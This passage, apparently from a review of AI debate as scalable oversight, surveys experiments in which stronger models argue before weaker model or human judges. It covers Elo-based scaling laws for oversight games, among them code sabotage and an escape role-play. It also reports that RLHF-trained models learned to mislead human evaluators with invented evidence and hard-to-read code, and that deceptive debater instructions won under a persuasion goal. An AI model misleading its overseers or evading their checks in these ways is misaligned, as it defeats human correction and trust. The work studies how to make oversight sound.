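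Extra text in favour of an answer doesn't explain the gain. When two consultants each wrote and defended an answer, the larger Qwen pair's macro-F1 rose by a statistically insignificant 2 points over ordinary consultancy, and the smaller pair's fell by nearly 6. This control covered only the two Qwen pairs, and it gave the extra computation to a second advocate instead of the judge, which might have used it to check the answer several times.

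Where debate helped, it mostly reduced false acceptances, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points compared with consultancy, while false rejections stayed about the same. The F1 score rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong answers and by 4 to 7 points for right ones. A judge that saw only the generator's defence became more likely to accept any answer. In debate, the critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program fails or a grid that breaks the proposed rule.

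A critic can correct a judge that is too suspicious as well as one that is too lenient. When the Opus judge saw only the answer, it rejected many correct solutions to puzzles it couldn't solve. Adding the critic's opening raised its acceptance of right answers by 33 points, but also raised its acceptance of wrong answers by 9. With the larger Qwen pair, the same addition cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 35 points and barely changed the acceptance of right ones.

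### Two conditions: a better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold together:

- The critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer.
- The judge treats the criticism as a claim to check, and doesn't merely summarise it as testimony.

The first condition is narrower than the common premise that checking answers is easier than producing them. In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking than at solving. It solved about 60% to 74% of the problems and scored 76% to 91% on checking. Two of the pairs still gained nothing. Their judges were already about as good at checking as the critics, so the critics had little to add.

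To test the second condition, the team reviewed samples of the judges' written reasoning and counted how often a judge with the right verdict had worked through the problem itself:

| Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
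| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

Each figure comes from 51 to 89 verdicts and could be off by 10 points or more, but the drop for gpt-oss is far larger than that.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The three pairs that gained met both conditions and the other two met neither, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would be enough. The pairs that gained were also the most capable, so the two conditions may be signs of something more general.

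Other results raise doubts about how much the judges' checking contributed. On the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 ended within 3 points of the critic's, so an overseer who trusted the critic could have used its opinion directly. The judge matters when the critic is wrong or dishonest, but it did poorly when the critic was wrong. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the team's forum post on the work, reports that the recall of the judge in the larger Qwen pair (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is to be expected, because critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But the post suggests that the judges were probably rubber-stamping the critic's view, despite instructions to verify it.

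The critic and judge in every pair also came from the same developer, so they may have had the same blind spots. A commenter on the post suggested mixing model families. The team agreed that shared errors were a likely problem and planned to test this.

Elasky and colleagues recommend checking both conditions before using debate to label answers. Checking them requires problems that have known answers and are similar to the ones the judge will face. Such problems are hard to collect for the tasks that most need oversight.

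### How much the baseline matters

Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge improves. Elasky and colleagues kept the transcripts of the larger Qwen pair and changed only the judge, replacing the 35-billion-parameter model with the 122-billion one that had played the debaters. They also tried instructions without the passages that told the judge to distrust the generator's defence and construct its own test:

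| Judge and instructions | Open consultancy | Full debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14 points |
| 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7 points |
| 122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3 points |
| 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 2 points (not significant) |

The debate scores stay almost the same. Nearly all of the change comes from consultancy, where the judge has to rely on its own ability. This agrees with the first condition, because a judge as capable as the critic gains little from the critic's arguments.

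The original instructions seem to have made the smaller judge perform worse. In some cases both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the judge invented a counterexample, made an arithmetic mistake while tracing it, and rejected the program. Half of the 14-point lead therefore came from instructions that made the baseline worse. With gpt-oss, though, simpler instructions lowered the score in every format, by 2 to 7 points, partly because the judge more often returned a verdict that couldn't be parsed automatically.

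The importance of the baseline is even clearer in mathematics, which the paper had left out because a solution's reasoning and its final answer can disagree. In one trial debate, the final answer was right, but the critic had accepted the main step without verifying it. In another, about handing out candy to 25 students, the critic confirmed the arithmetic behind a wrong answer and never questioned how the generator had read the problem.

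The June 2026 version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* nevertheless adds results on more than 700 competition problems, again scored by final answer:

| Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Open consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
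| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The post counts the first two pairs as successes, for a total of five out of eight. But consultancy made all three judges worse than the answer alone did, because the generator persuaded them to accept wrong answers. For the larger Qwen pair, debate beat consultancy by 15 points but the answer alone by only 5. For gpt-oss, debate did no better than the answer alone. An overseer can label an answer without letting the generator argue for it, so the answer alone is the more demanding baseline here. On code and logic, debate beat that baseline by 15 to 19 points for the three successful pairs.

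Unreliable answer keys can also distort these comparisons. In the team's earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the judge's false acceptance rate was 90% with debate and 30% with the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the benchmark. One task required a series of dates that included both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but its test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions and the judge accepted them, but the faulty test counted those verdicts as errors. A review, mostly by other models, flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

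### Whether the critic has to be an opponent

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. On the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict after the full debate as after the critic's opening in 94% to 99% of cases. The team therefore suggests labeling answers with a procedure that needs less computation, in which a generator answers, a critic comments once, and a judge decides.

That result depends on what the team counts as a rebuttal. The critic reads the answer before writing its opening, so the opening is already a reply. Only the later speeches, which both sides write at the same time, count as rebuttals. One good critique was enough for these judges, but the critics were not trying to mislead, so the result doesn't show that a generator can always leave a misleading critique unanswered.

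In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments said the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that grades the answer and passes its notes to another model. The critic is free to agree, and both debaters can see the reasoning behind its decision. Oversight has to work when the models are trying to win, so the commenter thought researchers should test the adversarial case.

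The team accepted the description and called its format collaborative. It had chosen the format for a fair comparison with open consultancy. It also described rewards that might make the format work in training. If the generator and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both lose if they are wrong and otherwise receive nothing. That last penalty is hard to apply because, without a known answer, only the judge can decide that both are wrong, and neither model has given it a reason to think so. The team plans to train models with these rewards and with strictly opposed ones.

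The objection limits how much the 2026 results show about debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it, but the results do show that an honest second opinion from a stronger model can help a weaker judge. In the 2024 experiments, one side did have to argue for a wrong answer, and debate helped little when nothing was hidden from the judge. The forced opponent may not explain the difference, because the models, tasks and scoring also changed. Elasky and colleagues don't claim to reconcile the two sets of results.

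The same commenter also questioned the use of macro-F1. A judge that guesses can score higher by accepting half the answers than by accepting nearly all of them, so debate might look better only because it makes judges accept fewer answers. The team calculated how large this effect could be for the larger Qwen pair on code, where the judge accepted 79% of answers after debate and 86% after consultancy. Judges guessing at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of one point, while the actual difference between debate and consultancy was 14 points.

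The team then repeated the comparison with Youden's J, which doesn't reward guessing at any rate of acceptance:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A judge that ignores the merits accepts both kinds equally often and scores 0. All five successes remained significant by this measure. Balanced accuracy, (J + 1)/2, rose by 13 to 14 points in the three successes on code and logic but by only about 6 points in the two on mathematics.

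Debaters in all these experiments argue in ordinary prose, without the rules that the protocols in the previous section impose. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### Rating the overseer and the overseen

A practical overseer would want to know how far ahead of the judge the debaters can be before debate stops working. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, approach this by treating oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. They use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Every model receives one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, fitted to the results of matches between all the models. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

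p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard has an even chance of winning when its rating equals its opponent's, and a 1 in 11 chance when it is rated 400 points lower. The team measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. It then fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability, allowing for flat stretches where a model is too weak to play and where more ability no longer helps.

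In the debate game, the Guard judges while Houdinis argue for opposite answers over three rounds, on 20 questions from each of four datasets. The other games are Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy; Backdoor Code, in which the Guard inspects programs for sabotage; and Wargames, a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from its developer.

On three of the four debate datasets, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. This is plausible because a stronger model argues better for both the true answer and the false one. On the fourth, BoolQ, ability made little difference for judges or debaters. In Backdoor Code, however, Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did. Stronger models produced more sabotage that worked, though it was no harder to spot.

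Engels and colleagues use these lines to estimate the success of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Two steps that each succeed 72% of the time succeed together only 52% of the time. With the best number of steps, and a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, the estimates are:

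| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's lead comes mostly from the rules. A judge can win half of all debates by tossing a coin, whereas a player acting at random almost never wins the other games. Debate's 51.7% is less than two points better than a coin toss, so the table is no reason to prefer debate when the gap in ability is large.

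The 400-point figure is also an extrapolation. The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, and the figure assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond that range. The ratings also don't separate the benefit of the debate from the judge's prior knowledge. A stronger judge will get more of the questions right with or without debaters, so the line for judges could rise even if the debates didn't help them.

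## Whether more persuasive debaters bring the judge closer to the truth

A debater is persuasive if judges tend to choose the answer it argues for. Researchers can measure this by counting wins, without knowing the right answers. That makes winning an attractive training goal for questions nobody can answer, provided that judges are right more often when debaters are more persuasive.

When one debater defends the true answer and the other a false one, the judge's accuracy equals the honest debater's win rate. On the Elo scale from the previous section, equal ratings give 50% accuracy, and this doesn't change if training adds 300 points to both debaters. A 100-point advantage for the honest debater gives 64%, and a 200-point advantage gives 76%. More persuasive debaters help the judge only if the honest debater's rating rises more than the other's. Engels and colleagues found that stronger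 debaters were no harder to judge on most of their datasets, which is what equal gains would produce.

### Debaters selected for persuasiveness

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a case in which greater persuasiveness helped the true side more than the false side. Their models, such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, are now several generations old. Both debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens. The judge saw only a question, two possible answers and three rounds of arguments, each at most 150 words long. A tool marked the quotations that matched the story exactly.

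The team made debaters more persuasive mainly through best-of-N selection. The debater writes N versions of an argument, and another model, without access to the story, picks the one it rates most likely to convince the judge. In a second method, a model criticises the draft and the debater rewrites it. Neither method uses the right answer. The team applied these methods to four models, producing 20 debaters of varying skill.

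A debater that faces its own copy wins half the time on average, however skilled it is, so the team measured persuasiveness in a tournament between different debaters, with each pair arguing both sides. It then measured the judge's accuracy on other questions, in debates between copies of the same debater. Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the right answer. Both this advantage and the judge's accuracy grew with the debaters' overall rating. The pattern also held with two other models as judges.

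With GPT-4-Turbo as the expert, picking the best of 16 arguments, the accuracies were:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |

In consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Because the consultant has the wrong answer half the time,

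accuracy = ½ + ½ × (win rate when right − win rate when wrong).

Suppose a consultant argues for the right answer half the time, and convinces the judge 80% of the time when right and 50% when wrong. The judge's accuracy is 65%. If selection raises these rates to 90% and 70%, the consultant is more persuasive in both roles, but accuracy falls to 60%. If the consultant always wins, accuracy is 50%. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models already argued well for right answers, so selection had more room to improve the arguments for wrong ones.

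The judge was also unusually easy for a consultant to convince. It agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used a better calibrated judge and still found that accuracy rose with the debaters' skill. They found no such relationship for consultants. Preliminary results from the NYU Alignment Research Group were less favourable to debate, because accuracy also rose with skill in baselines that lacked debate's distinctive features.

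### How much the quotations explain

Khan and colleagues tested the quotation tool by running debates with arguments alone, with quotations alone, and with both. Judges did worst with arguments alone, because the dishonest debater could lie more easily. They did best with quotations alone, so the debaters' arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

Much of the honest debater's advantage therefore seems to come from checkable evidence. A story usually contains more passages that support the right answer, and the tool stops the other side from inventing passages. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters made more up. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Selecting for persuasiveness may have worked largely by finding better quotations.

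The exchange between the debaters seems to have mattered less. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and letting human judges ask questions made no difference. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 tests, selecting persuasive speeches made no significant difference either.

Some persuasive features had nothing to do with evidence. Debaters' ratings rose when they could write longer arguments, because the judge favoured length. The main experiment kept lengths nearly equal, so debaters could not win simply by writing more. A developer who trained debaters to win would first have to find and remove such advantages that are unrelated to evidence.

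The models may also have been bad at arguing for wrong answers. Debaters often conceded when assigned one, although the team revised the instructions to discourage this. Khan and colleagues note that training had made these models tend towards honesty, and they leave open whether debate would work with deceptive models.

A related explanation is that models argue better for what they already believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect, but its experiment could not measure the judge's accuracy. A capable model usually believes the right answer to factual questions, so an advantage for its own opinion looks like an advantage for the truth. On questions the model gets wrong, that advantage would favour the wrong side. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) raises the same possibility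 about models that argue with people. In one of its experiments, arguing for the truth gave human persuaders a significant advantage but gave models none, although the models were more persuasive overall.

### Rewarding persuasion or rewarding truth

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, kept the rules of debate fixed and changed only the goal. They again used stories that the judge couldn't read. They improved written instructions for debaters instead of training models, starting with 35 instructions in seven families, such as logic, flattery and deception. In each of 20 generations, they deleted the less successful half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest. In one family, kept deliberately bad as a control, they deleted the better half instead. Under the persuasion goal, an instruction succeeded when its debater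 won. Under the truth goal, the two instructions in a debate shared the credit when the judge chose the right answer.

With the persuasion goal, the judge was often at least as accurate on new questions as with the truth goal, and its accuracy usually fell less from the selection questions to the new ones. However, some runs used as few as three questions for selection, and a method that uses the answers can easily overfit to so few. In one run with a small model and ten questions, an instruction's rating correlated at 0.89 with the judge's accuracy on new questions. The family of deliberately bad instructions probably strengthened that correlation, because they did poorly on both measures.

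A correlation during early improvement may not last. In another run, logical instructions led for most of the 20 generations, but the deception family, whose starting instructions included "You lie" and "You invent data", overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only goal, since it can encourage deception.

### When nobody argues back

Without an opponent, a model can earn approval by making its mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward usually comes from a reward model that imitates human judgments.

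They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about stories and one to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one that imitated verdicts on this task and one based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

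People then checked the answers without knowing whether a model had written them before or after its training. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted its answers more often:

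| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the students' tests but failed others. The students spent slightly more time on these programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

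In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original paper's training code and found serious problems. The code cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they reran the original setup, the model answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B.

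They then repeated the story experiment with the general reward, giving both the model and the reward model the full text. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. When they kept the other changes but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the other two experiments or repeat the tests with people. The original team replied that they had limited the information intentionally, since real evaluators can't check long texts either.

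The re-examination doesn't contradict the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but the 2024 results no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect. In that training, the models could rarely be right and the reward model could never detect when they were, so persuasion was the main way to increase reward. An overseer could face something similar on tasks too difficult to check. Khan's judges couldn't read the story either, but they had verified quotations and an opponent's objections. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that wrong consultants sharply lowered model judges' accuracy, while debate kept it steadier.

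### Selecting answers that survive a critic

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether a critic can prevent a generator from exploiting a weak judge. To save compute, the group selected among sampled outputs instead of training the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each transcript with a one-word answer, and the score was its probability of answering "yes".

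To imitate stronger training, the team calculated what would happen if the generator drew n solutions and kept the one with the highest score. In a pool of N solutions, the one ranked r from the bottom has a probability of

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

of being kept. With 50 solutions and n = 20, the top-scoring one has a 33% chance, compared with 2% when n = 1. An optimised critic does the reverse, keeping the critique that lowers the score most. The generator then favours solutions that keep a high score after such critiques.

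The team measured how often the selected solution was correct, whereas Khan and colleagues measured how often the judge was correct. The first measure is closer to what a developer wants from training. A judge that gives many wrong verdicts can still improve the generator if it tends to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.

On ten programming problems from LiveCodeBench, selecting for what convinced the judge, with no critic, raised the generator's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Giving the generator as many extra thinking tokens as the debate used didn't help as much. Optimising the critic brought no statistically significant gain over its ordinary critiques.

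The other tasks gave different results. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, selecting against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On formal proofs in Lean, a critic helped, but a rebuttal lowered accuracy, and extra thinking helped more than debate did. The main experiments covered only 28 problems in total, chosen because Sonnet usually failed them. Another 30, picked at random from those Sonnet sometimes solved, showed similar trends.

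The critics had to attack every solution, so they argued for a falsehood whenever the solution was right. (Kenton and colleagues also tried a critic told to defend wrong solutions.) Even a critic on the right side can win with a bad argument. In one published example, a program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a tree. After a weak critique, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic tested the formula on two points joined to a centre, where it gives 6, and claimed that the answer should be 4. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The program was wrong, but the right answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to the first point, one step back, and three more on average to reach the second. The post presents this critique as a successful counterexample.

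According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while favouring the most damaging ones had little effect except in programming debates with rebuttals. This may explain why optimising the critic added so little. An optimised critic might still be useful on harder problems or with stronger pressure on the generator. Selection works on one problem at a time, so it can't show whether a model in training would learn a trick that fools the judge on every problem.

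### Debates in which the honest side could not reply

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, report that small models can persuade a judge to choose a wrong answer over the right one. They tested five models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the right answer, another argued for a wrong one, and a third judged.

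Their main measure gives more weight to confident mistakes. It is the judge's total confidence on the questions it got wrong, divided by its total confidence on all questions. Suppose a judge gets one of four verdicts wrong, with a confidence of 0.9 in that verdict and 0.5 in each of the others. Its ordinary error rate is 25%, but its weighted rate is 0.9/2.4, or 37.5%. For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when each side wrote about 90 to 120 words. Some judges stayed confident even when they were wrong.

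The contest was unequal, however, because the honest side had to be neutral and avoid persuasion, while its opponent had to be forceful and emotional and admit no doubt. Each side spoke only once, so the honest side never got to point out its opponent's errors. The experiment shows that a small model can choose a forceful falsehood over a plain statement of fact, but not that the dishonest side would win if both sides argued equally hard and could reply.

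Agarwal and Khanna also don't report how the judges answered without seeing any arguments, so their results don't separate the effect of persuasion from the judges' lack of knowledge. For example, one question asks which historic Spanish football club called "Real" played in white and black. The right answer is Real Unión, and the persuasive side argued for Real Madrid. A judge that had never heard of Real Unión might have picked Real Madrid without any argument.

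*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* isolates the effect of rhetoric more carefully. Its debaters argued over who committed the crime in a detective story, and both had a rebuttal. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding jargon or length. Among 369 human judges, this moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, equivalent to about 60 Elo points in an otherwise even debate. The researchers rewrote the honest side as often as the dishonest one, so the result shows that rhetoric can win votes for either side, but not that it helps the dishonest side more.

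That experiment may overstate the effect, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not expose fallacies introduced by the rewriting. A lack of replies can't explain the drop in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, because both sides had three rounds to answer each other. Both sides also had the same instructions to use logic and rhetoric and never to concede.

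## How people judge AI debates

Most judges in the experiments so far were language models. Debate is also meant to help people oversee AI systems, but two early experiments with human judges found no benefit.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions about stories from QuALITY. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds per question and could search the whole story. With the story alone, they were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the team had chosen the wrong answer. When they also saw passages the writers had picked out, they were right 72% to 74% of the time. When the writers' arguments were added to the passages, accuracy was 68% to 72%. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had mistrusted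 the arguments and ignored them.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals because the writers in the earlier study had not answered one another. It used 16 judges who had done well in a trial and allowed them five minutes per judgment. They answered correctly 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% when they also saw arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judges could also decline to answer. When the scoring strongly encouraged this, they were wrong 13.7% of the time without the arguments and 13.3% with them.

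The first clear success came in 2023, with *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

Several things had changed at once, so the experiment can't show which changes mattered. The judges could no longer read the story, so they relied on what the debaters told them and quoted from it. The judges could also ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they liked, so a debater always had to expect another reply. Many of the debaters had experience in competitive debate.

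The two experiments also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with quotations alone, and all of the benefit came from the quotations. The 2023 experiment compared debate with consultancy and had no condition with quotations alone. The results may therefore not conflict, especially since Khan and colleagues later found that judges did best when they saw only quotations.

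Having an opponent protected judges from skilled liars. With no opponent to challenge them, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of all consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. GPT-4 was much less convincing when it argued for the wrong answer. When it replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. In consultancy, they were right more often when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), perhaps because its false arguments were easy to spot.

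In a third of the mistakes in human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply to the new reasoning. These mistakes look easy to prevent with a rule requiring one more round. In 46% of the mistakes, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story.

Overconfidence is harder to fix. When judges were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right only 88% of the time. The experiment scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who assigned the right answer a probability of 1% would score −6.6. Although 84% of the verdicts after human debates were right, the average score was −0.89, barely better than the −1 a judge would get by saying 50% at the start and stopping there.

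### Claims on which people already have opinions

Unlike readers of an unfamiliar story, the judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* already had views on the subject. They assessed 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks filter less well than surgical ones. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 with sceptical ones. Each judge first recorded an opinion, then either followed a debate between two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or consulted one copy arguing for an assigned side. Both formats lasted three rounds, and in both GPT-4o cited sources and the judge could ask questions.

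| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The study's headline 10-point advantage is the difference between the two final scores, 70.1% and 60.0%. Debate itself improved the judges' accuracy by about 7 points.

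The study also reports that debate's advantage over a single adviser was much larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptical ones (4.7 points, not significant). Debate helped both groups equally, so the difference comes from the single adviser, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and met an adviser arguing for the wrong one, only 39.5% kept their answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptical judges. Mainstream judges may have trusted the adviser more. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance, since a test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judges' beliefs gave a p-value of 0.13.

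Judges' confidence ratings were also better after debate. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where they heard one adviser. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and clearly worse after consultancy.

The researchers then replaced the people with GPT-4o, giving each copy the age, politics, beliefs and other traits of a real participant. These judges reached 78.5% when the debaters knew the judge's persona and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona reached 69.8%, about the same as people.

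The personas made the model a better judge, but not one that judged more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with the human verdicts 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges with accuracies of 78% and 70% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. A developer therefore couldn't use such judges to predict how a particular group of people would rule.

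### Ten topics that few people know

The largest of these experiments, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used topics on which most people have only vague opinions, such as nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. It reports judgments from 507 people, although its results tables cover 493.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The researchers kept the numbers of participants with right and wrong beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between two specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and gave up. They chose again after reading three rounds of debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most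 100 words per turn. Each person judged only one debate.

| Condition | Judgments | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% |
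| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In the main debate condition, 19 of the 92 people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong, so the number who were right rose from 38 to 53 (57.6%). This improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028, after correction for the number of tests). It is less clear that their final answers were better than guessing, because someone choosing between the two options by tossing a coin would get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9% of the time.

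People with the wrong general belief improved more, partly because they started with a lower score. They were right about the specific statement 20.0% of the time before the debate and 44.4% after it, so they were still wrong more than half the time. People with the right general belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%.

The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than the two headline results suggest. The final scores differ by 9 percentage points (53 of 92 against 39 of 80), which could easily happen by chance in groups of this size. The difference in improvement is larger, but the debate group started 10 points lower and had more errors to correct. Worryingly, consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, while accuracy fell slightly. After debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68.

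Combining the main condition with the two groups that went on to a discussion gives a better estimate of debate's effect, since people in those groups also judged a debate alone first. Of these 324 people, 48.5% were right before the debate and 58.6% after it. The gain of 10 points is smaller than the 16 points in the main condition, but it is based on more than three times as many people.

The researchers also asked some participants about a different statement on the same topic after the debate. For example, a person who had read about the 1970s ban might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the benefit carries over. That score was not significantly above chance, and the true difference from the main condition could be anywhere from 13 points worse to 15 points better.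 These participants also answered different questions before and after the debate, so the rise from 50.6% doesn't measure whether they changed their minds on a single question.

The format may have made the dishonest side's job unnecessarily hard. Debaters had to argue in line with the general statement as well as the specific one, so the false side in the aircraft debate had to claim that reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed, which its opponent could rebut by citing Concorde. A debater free to choose its own arguments could have admitted that Concorde flew and lied only about the law.

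### Voting and discussion among judges

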